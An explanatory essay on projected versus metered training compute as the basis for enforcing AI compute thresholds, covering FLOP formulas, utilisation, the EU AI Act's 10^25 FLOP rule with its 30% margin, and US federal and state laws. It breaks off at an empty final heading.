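# Projected versus metered compute in enforcing limits on AI training

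## What is counted, and how projecting differs from metering

Several laws and treaty proposals regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. To enforce such a rule, an overseer needs a figure for each training run, taken either from the developer's plan before the run begins (projection) or from a record that builds up while the chips work (metering). The two figures rarely match exactly, and the gap between them, here called drift, can determine whether a run is lawful.

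An AI model is a large set of numerical values, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers pass data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. A language model's data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for months. Each multiplication or addition on those chips is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of the machine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP/s is the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20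 FLOP.

A developer may lawfully cross a threshold, but doing so triggers duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses "compute threshold" for the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, which is closer to a cap. The difference affects how accurate the compute count must be. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and they think the exact method of counting is not critical while the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a filter, where a small error means one unneeded or missed evaluation, but under a cap the same error can turn a lawful run into a violation.

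Someone also has to decide which computation belongs to the run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run on text, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to it and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, counted post-training as well. It noted that reinforcement learning had taken a significant part of the Chinese company DeepSeek's compute. The study excludes failed experiments and data preparation. A meter on the chips would count those too, so no one could assign even a perfect reading to one model without the operator's records.

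### The numbers an overseer might use

Before a training run starts, its compute can only be projected. The developer calculates the projection from the approximate size of the model, the amount of data it will process and the chips available. Erben and colleagues describe how the projection becomes more certain as the run approaches. Three to twelve months ahead, while the developer is still planning infrastructure, uncertainty is very high. Two to six weeks ahead, small-scale experiments provide some empirical evidence for the estimate. Within the last two weeks, once the developer has committed the hardware and fixed the configuration, they rate the estimate as high-confidence. They give no percentages for these stages, so an overseer cannot tell from them how far actual use might exceed the projection.

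An estimate made after training uses either the finished model's size and training data or the chips used and the training time. Outsiders can make one if the developer publishes enough of this information. Erben and colleagues list compute at this point as known with "complete certainty". That is hard to reconcile with their warning that the standard formulas only approximate compute, since driver settings and compiler optimisations change what the chips execute.

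A capacity ceiling limits the hardware that someone may own or rent, whatever they do with it, so it doesn't require measuring the training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes total FLOP, which shows how much work a customer has done over a period, from FLOP/s, which shows how much capacity the customer has at a given moment. A capacity ceiling does not limit how long a developer trains, so one with half the chips can train for twice as long and reach the same total.

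The operator's log is a company's or cloud provider's record of its own machines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier companies probably track compute meticulously, because they need to manage costs and plan infrastructure. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a cloud provider could use such records to calculate each customer's FLOP, starting with the chips' peak speed and active seconds, and then check the result against billed chip-hours. If the provider cannot measure how heavily the chips were used, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value, so the log would combine metered hours with an assumed intensity of use.

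When the parties are rivals, an overseer may want a meter that the operator cannot alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and outside sensors such as power meters. Inspectors could then check whether a data centre's declared uses add up to the total estimated from the sensors, a procedure known as compute accounting. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested, so overseers mostly cannot get measurements of this kind today.

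### Two formulas

Erben and colleagues set out both of the standard ways to arrive at a total in FLOP. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the run achieves. The other starts from the model:

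C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters active for each token, which can be fewer than the model's total because some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4, because it computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the signals that flow between layers.

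The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the omitted part at about 2% of the total in pre-training, but it can be much larger. On the figures in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), attention accounts for 12.9 billion of the 57.9 billion FLOP per token, or 22%, for a model of 8 billion parameters and passages of 8,192 tokens. An overseer who accepts 6 × P × D should at least ask how long the training passages are.

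### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Both formulas, as developers normally use them, count the operations that the training calculation requires, but chips often perform more. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls the required operations model FLOP and the operations actually performed hardware FLOP. The difference arises mostly from a shortage of memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a developer without room to store them can discard and later recalculate them. Doing this for the whole model adds a forward pass, which raises the total by a third, from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. In a timing test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation increased the running time by 39%. The paper's method recalculates only the results that need little computation, which added 2.7% and 1.6% to the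 FLOP for two of the largest models of the day.

Current practice leaves repeated work out of the count. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for instance, does not count recomputation or inactive experts. This suits engineers, who want to know how much useful work they get from a chip. Under a legal limit, however, a developer could correctly report a total in model FLOP while a meter inside the chips correctly showed up to 33% more. A rule that relies on a meter therefore has to state which of the two totals it limits.

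### Utilisation

Chips spend much of a run waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for language models, and the figure depends heavily on the job. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on the same four chips, of which the smallest used about one eighth of the peak speed and the mid-sized ones 48% to 52%. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady utilisation of 21%, which falls to 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart. Software changes alone can also raise utilisation substantially. *InfraRSI* (2026), which describes a system that tunes training code automatically, reports that mean utilisation rose from 17.4% to 30.0%, yielding 1.7 times the model FLOP from the same chips in the same hours.

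Peak speed needs care too, because it depends on the number format and on what the manufacturer advertises. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* halves NVIDIA's figure for a 72-chip rack because that figure assumes a special kind of sparse arithmetic. An overseer who missed the halving would double the estimate. Chips also run faster with shorter numbers, typically twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* calculates utilisation against the 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs, so its figures give the right total only when multiplied by that same peak.

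A more awkward problem is that U can itself be calculated from token throughput. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines model FLOP utilisation as tokens per second times the FLOP that each token requires, divided by peak speed. None of these values comes from a counter in the chip, which is why *Innata-0* (2026) labels its own utilisation figures analytical estimates. If U is calculated this way, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out of the hardware formula, leaving tokens times FLOP per token, which is 6 × P × D again.

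This weakens a check that Erben and colleagues recommend, in which the regulator asks for both estimates and compares them. If the developer derived U from its own token count, the two estimates will agree whether or not that count is true. The comparison is useful only if some of the data comes from another source, such as chip-hours inferred from energy use, which Erben and colleagues also suggest. Even then, honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that under-reported by a factor of four would fall between the two.

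### Errors and the safety margin

Take an invented developer with 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is about the 16-bit figure that *InfraRSI* uses for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The plan is to train for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

16,000 × 5.18 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The other formula gives the same total for a model with 400 billion active parameters and 13.7 trillion training tokens. The 60 days yield 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation turns out to be 30%, and 4.1 × 10^25 if it is 50%.

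The estimate of duration can also be wrong. Suppose the developer's estimates of duration and utilisation are each typically off by 25%. The projection multiplies the two, so if their errors are independent, the relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The projection is then typically off by √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 35%, and sometimes by more. If duration and utilisation both turn out 25% higher than estimated, actual use is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times the projection, or 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

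The assumption of independence is convenient but often false. A developer who has fixed the number of tokens in advance will train for longer if the chips run slowly. If utilisation is a fifth below plan, training takes a quarter longer and total compute does not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). For this developer, a projection from parameters and tokens is much more reliable than one from chips and days, and actual compute departs from it mainly because of decisions such as adding data or repeating part of the run. Projections are less reliable for a developer who reserves the chips for a period and keeps training for as long as the model improves.

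An overseer who enforces a cap on the strength of a projection has to leave room for these errors. If actual use may exceed the projection by a fraction m, only projections up to

limit / (1 + m)

are safe. The distance between that figure and the limit is the safety margin. With an invented cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and m at 35%, the highest safe projection is 3.7 × 10^25, and the run above, at 3.3 × 10^25, may go ahead. With m at 56% the highest safe projection falls to 3.2 × 10^25, and the overseer has to refuse the same run. The EU accepts an error of 30% in a provider's estimate, and that value would put the line at 3.8 × 10^25. The cost of a large m falls on careful developers, who give up compute that the rule would have allowed them. At 56% they lose more than a third of it.

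### What each can stop

Metering needs a smaller margin than projecting because it does not require an estimate of duration or, if the meter reads the chips directly, of utilisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) holds that nobody can verify or enforce a compute threshold without monitoring how chips are used. That is true of a developer who lies about the plan, but an honest one can comply on a projection alone. A projection also lets an overseer refuse a run before it begins, whereas a meter shows a breach only as it happens.

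Suppose the invented run goes ahead under the cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but utilisation and duration both exceed the plan, so that the chips work at 50% utilisation for 75 days. After ten days the meter reads 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 5.5 × 10^24 under the plan. The overseer can see that the run is ahead of schedule, but has no grounds to intervene, because at that pace the run would still be under the cap after the planned 60 days, at 4.1 × 10^25. The 15 extra days would take it over the cap. When the meter reaches the cap after 73 days, the developer already has a model trained up to the limit, and an order to stop prevents only the last two days of training.

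## The EU AI Act threshold and the provider's own estimate

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses a compute threshold to regulate the largest AI models and relies on the company that trains a model to count the compute. The threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51(2), such a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A model with these capabilities is classified as having "systemic risk". The company that places it on the EU market, called its provider, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, even if the company is based outside the EU.

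In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its reading of these rules in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider who departs from them takes a risk.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and may use forecast benchmark results if training is still under way. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it considers that a model with such measures still poses the risk they address. It will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider just above that threshold has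 a better case than one at five times the threshold. The obligations continue to apply while the Commission decides.

### When a provider knows

Article 52(1), on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* page, gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The article does not specify how sure a provider has to be. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP plainly knows before training starts that the model will meet the requirement, but a company that plans 9 × 10^24 may find out only near the end of the run.

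The European Commission relies on recital 112, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, in which the legislators observed that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission concludes that a provider should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate falls short, the provider should closely monitor its actual and expected compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is going to. The notification contains the total in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

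So the EU relies on projection for runs that will clearly cross the threshold and on the provider's own monitoring for the others. Projection makes the notification due earlier. In the invented run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days, if the provider makes its estimate on the day training starts, the notification is due by day 14. If the two weeks instead started when metered compute passed 10^25 FLOP, they would start on day 18 and the notification would be due by day 32, when the run would already have used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

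Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre informed the EU's work on these rules, proposed that providers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also asked for more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. On their timeline, the commitment comes in the last two weeks before the run, so under the Act's two-week deadline a notification could still arrive as late as the start of training. Their proposal has a practical advantage over the Commission's, because an outsider could use the contracts and invoices from a chip reservation to work out when the two weeks began. The date of an internal estimate is much harder to establish.

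The Commission says a provider may have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. This is a lower bar than "known" in Article 52(1), and the difference matters most for estimates close to the threshold.

Monitoring has to continue after pre-training because the European Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's life. Suppose a model finishes pre-training at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider then uses another 20% of that compute on reinforcement learning. The total reaches 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider must notify the Commission, possibly long after the model went on sale. A provider could contest this by citing AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which describes the cumulative total as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". A court might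 therefore have to decide whether training after release counts.

### What counts towards the total

In general, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and exclude, and says it may change the list of exclusions as technology develops.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
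| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave |
| Generation of synthetic data that the public cannot access, including samples that the provider discards | Generation of synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training of existing weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training of a parent model whose outputs teach the new model (distillation) |
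| | Training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail and whose results the provider discards |
| | Recomputation of activations (intermediate results) to save memory |

Synthetic data can add a lot to a provider's compute total. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. If a model generates its own training data at that ratio, each token used in training takes ten forward passes to produce, or 20 FLOP per active parameter, plus 6 to train on. The total of 26 is more than four times the 6 that the usual formula gives for training alone. A provider that estimates its compute only from parameters and training tokens could therefore be far outside the 30% margin.

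Discarded samples are also hard to distinguish from a failed experiment. If a provider generates a billion samples and keeps 1% of them, all the compute counts, but none of it counts if the provider abandons the whole batch because the method did not work. The chips do the same work in both cases, and only the provider's records show which one happened.

The Commission excludes recomputation, so the EU's threshold is set in model FLOP. A meter would overstate that total because it would count recomputation and the other excluded compute. If a cluster's meter read 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider could truthfully report that only 9 × 10^24 counted towards the model.

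Erben and colleagues recommended a similar structure, which counts all compute that directly updates a deployed model's parameters unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. The Commission's general rule is broader because it also covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities without updating its parameters, such as compute used to generate synthetic data. This makes the rule harder to evade but leaves more for the provider to interpret.

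### Plans and records in the same formula

The annex to the guidelines offers both standard formulas and lets providers use any other method that is accurate enough. For the hardware formula, the European Commission asks for the number of chips "used or expected to be used" and the actual or expected duration and utilisation. A provider can therefore enter planned values before the run to get a projection, and logged values afterwards to get something close to a metered total. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

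The notification rules do not require a provider already over the threshold to replace its projection with the logged total later, though the provider must keep the model's technical documentation up to date. This matters little for classification, since a model projected at 3 × 10^25 FLOP is classed as having systemic risk whether it ends at 2.5 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25. But the figures notified to the Commission may be largely projections, and anyone who wants to learn how far projections differ from final totals would need those totals as well.

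An estimate based on logged values can still have a large error. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on NVIDIA H100 chips. The developer published the hours, but the Commission had to assume the utilisation. It used 50%, for which the formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips ran below about 35%, the true total is more than 30% below that estimate. Utilisation of 35% is well inside the range that Erben and colleagues call usual for language models.

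The formula based on parameters and tokens can also underestimate compute, because it leaves out attention. The European Commission endorses it for "some" large dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. A footnote calls a model large enough if its parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its context, because attention then adds a negligible amount. Almost any model passes this test. A model with 8 billion parameters and passages of 8,192 tokens has more than ten million times as many parameters as one twelfth of its context, yet attention took 22% of the compute in such a model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*. The footnote should probably have compared the context with the width of the model's layers instead of its number of parameters. A provider who relied on the footnote and left attention out would find actual use about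 29% above the estimate, which is nearly all of the permitted error.

Providers must also count every operation equally, whatever the number format. This rule is simple to apply, but moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the operations per chip-hour, so a developer who switches reaches 10^25 FLOP in about half the time on the same machines. For such a run, a log of GPU-hours is useful only if it also records the format.

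### Thirty per cent either way

A provider's estimate must be accurate, in the provider's "best judgement", to within 30% of the figure it reports. The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult to obtain, for example before training is complete. The provider should document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainties. Because the standard is the provider's own judgement, a total that later proves 50% too low does not seem to be a breach in itself, provided that the documented assumptions were reasonable at the time.

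For an estimate E, the margin covers true values from 0.7 × E to 1.3 × E. If the estimate is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value may be anywhere from about 6.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model may be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The same is true of any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP (10^25 / 1.3) to about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP (10^25 / 0.7).

| Estimate (FLOP) | True values within the margin | True side of the threshold | What the provider does |
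|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below | Monitors |
| 8.5 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | Uncertain | Monitors |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Uncertain | Monitors |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 | Uncertain | Notifies |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above | Notifies |

Under the guidelines, the estimated value alone decides whether such a provider must first notify or monitor. Neither the part on notification nor the annex gives a separate instruction for an estimate whose margin straddles the threshold. The "reasonably likely" standard complicates this. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the 30% margin covers 95% of them. A provider with an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 then has about a 12% chance of being above the threshold, and at 9.5 × 10^24 the chance is more than a third. It is unclear whether a third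 counts as "reasonably likely". A cautious lawyer would probably advise the provider to notify, but the rule about the estimated value permits it to wait.

Being free to choose the method gives providers more room to report an estimate below the threshold. A provider might estimate 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from its chip records and 9 × 10^24 from its token count. If the true figure is 1.05 × 10^25, both estimates are within the margin, and the provider may rely on the lower one and report nothing. At the extreme, a model that used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could stay off the Commission's list because of an estimate that is within the margin.

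The Commission could have closed this gap by asking for notification of estimates from 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP upwards, which leaves the safety margin that a cap would need with errors of 30%. This would also have covered some models that actually used as little as 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's choice is defensible for a threshold that works as a filter. The provider also has to keep monitoring, and most of the uncertainty disappears as the run proceeds, because by the end the provider knows exactly how many tokens it used and how large the model is. Runs that end close to 10^25 FLOP remain difficult if they used a large share of synthetic data or their utilisation is uncertain.

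Two significant figures can also suggest more precision than the estimate has. The Commission's sample notification gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but with the permitted error the actual compute could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying a declared total from finding undeclared training runs. Their methods include comparing the results of the two formulas, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They add that a third party such as a cloud company might verify compute without seeing proprietary information. Few other facts about a model can be checked this way before release, which is part of compute's appeal as a regulatory measure.

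The comparison of formulas allows larger differences than the Commission's margin does. If two estimates of the same run are both within 30% of the true figure, the larger can be at most 1.3 / 0.7, or 1.86, times the smaller. Erben and colleagues allow honest estimates to differ by a factor of two, which would put at least one of them outside the margin. Their factor-of-ten test for non-compliance is also too loose to enforce the threshold, since it would miss a provider that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 7.5 × 10^24.

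Whistleblowers look more promising for this purpose, because an engineer who worked on the run would know about a false figure of that size. Once the Commission learns of one, it can designate a model whose provider failed to notify. The provider's obligations then date from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, so employees, rivals and researchers can notice if a model is missing.

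### The case for a higher threshold

Companies have put more effort into disputing the threshold than the method of counting compute. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that 10^25 FLOP covers less capable models than legislators intended. It asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the obligations began on 2 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by the following spring, experts and EU governments had also urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

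The wording of the Act supports the industry's case. It defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that this level will move as capabilities increase. A fixed threshold will eventually capture models that are no longer among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues also think that compute thresholds work best for identifying the top 10 to 20 models, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that tens of models exceed.

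The argument against raising the threshold is that a model does not become less risky because others have overtaken it. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms keep extracting more capability from less compute, and that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers use more compute for reasoning when a model answers a question. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP today may therefore be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount when legislators chose the threshold, yet raising the threshold to 10^26 would release it from the presumption. Recital 111 gives both algorithmic improvements and greater hardware efficiency as reasons to adjust the threshold, but these can support opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to track a fixed level of danger, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if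 the aim is to track the frontier.

Another argument for keeping the current threshold is that the provider of an unremarkable model may avoid the classification through the rebuttal procedure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But both routes require individual decisions, and a numerical threshold was attractive because it avoids them. With tens of models above the current threshold, raising it moderately and making active use of designation seems better, but only if the Commission has the staff to find the capable models that fall below it.

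Measurement error matters much less in this dispute than the choice of threshold. At the fourfold annual growth Heim and Koessler reported, the largest runs grow by 30% in little more than two months and tenfold in about 20. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore postpone the problem by less than two years. The zone of uncertainty would remain as wide in relative terms, running from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26.

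The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 as of late November 2026, the figure given in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, which is consolidated to 27 July 2026. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while further work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority. In April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to an update. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept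 their timetable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could designate models from that date, but it could not enforce the obligations until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that carries out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

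The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, writing as a lawyer for providers, describes a change from the very cooperative supervision of the first year. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional obligations. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool for companies that build on other firms' models and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool is one of the means of detection that Erben and colleagues recommended.

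In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which cover the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices, but it does not list training compute among the topics. It also reports on an open letter in which three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They were still asking for this in November, which suggests that the Commission had not yet gone beyond requests for information.

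The signatories also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute. The Commission's existing powers only partly allow this. It can demand a provider's assumptions and calculations, but evaluating the finished model would reveal little about how many operations went into it. To check that number, the Commission would need chip-hours, job logs and token counts, all held by the provider or the cloud company that rents it the chips.

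## Intended compute as a trigger in United States law

The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. Lawmakers in the United States instead made the developer's intention part of the test for who has duties, and set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A 2024 federal proposal would have applied to developers that merely planned to cross the threshold, but the state laws that followed apply only once the developer has also started training.

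### The federal reporting proposal of 2024

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", dual-use foundation models, which are large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed such companies in January 2024 and that September proposed making the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024).

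A developer would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The notification due on 15 April, for instance, would have listed every such run planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, its security, ownership of the model's parameters, and safety test results, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The listed topics do not include the planned total in FLOP, though BIS could have asked for it.

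These dates would have given the government three to six months' notice of a run planned well ahead. But a developer who decided on 16 April to start training in May would not have reported the run until July. Erben and colleagues rate the uncertainty of a compute estimate as very high three months or more before a run, yet BIS proposed no error margin and no test of how firm a plan had to be. It borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from the export-control regulations but did not use the word in the duties it proposed.

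BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in the formula 6 × P × D. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have counted as training, but the threshold applied to a "training run", and BIS did not explain whether successive runs on one model added up. A developer might have argued that 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and a separate 2 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning were two runs, each below the threshold.

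The proposal also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 of the chips in the invented run. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. BIS would have known where these clusters were and how fast they could run, so it could have asked an owner who declared no large run what the machines were doing. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony, so BIS could have compared a stated plan with purchase orders and job logs.

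None of this took effect. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists the proposal as never finalised. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act's powers but not the powers themselves, because the Act predates the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

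### Intention in three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

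New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act early in 2026, and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now repeat these phrases exactly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law "closely tracks the definitions, thresholds, and structural requirements" of the other two, so intended compute probably counts in Illinois in the same way.

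| Rule | When intended use counts | Later fine-tuning | Counting method and error margin | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 federal proposal | Up to six months before the run | Counts as training, with no rule for adding up runs | Multiply-and-add is two operations; no margin | BIS |
| California SB 53 | Once training has begun | Added to the original run | Neither | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
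| New York RAISE Act | Once training has begun | Added to the original run | Neither, but the regulator may make rules | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Attorney General; independent auditors from 2028 |

Because California's definition requires a developer to have "initiated" training, it provides little of the early warning that the federal proposal offered. A company that has reserved chips and approved a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP does not become a frontier developer in California until the first day of training.

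New York goes a little further. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A large company training its first frontier model in New York would therefore have to file before training starts. If it trains elsewhere, it need not file until it releases the model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, so the regulator learns who is developing frontier models but not how large any training run will be.

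None of the documents California requires from frontier developers has to include total training compute. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, with details such as its languages and intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Each developer works out for itself whether the law applies, and no authority receives the calculation.

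Without a prescribed method, that calculation can put the same training run on either side of the threshold. A run of 9 × 10^25 model FLOP with full recomputation makes the chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the California and New York definitions don't settle which total counts. They also leave out synthetic data, which the EU partly includes. Another gap concerns companies that fine-tune someone else's model. If such a company uses 10^24 FLOP on a model trained with 2 × 10^26, it releases a model above the threshold. The natural reading seems to be that the company is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used enough compute, though a court could disagree.

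The California Legislature anticipated some of these problems. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims conflict because a developer's intention is the earliest evidence available but also the hardest for outsiders to check.

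### A run that outgrows its plan

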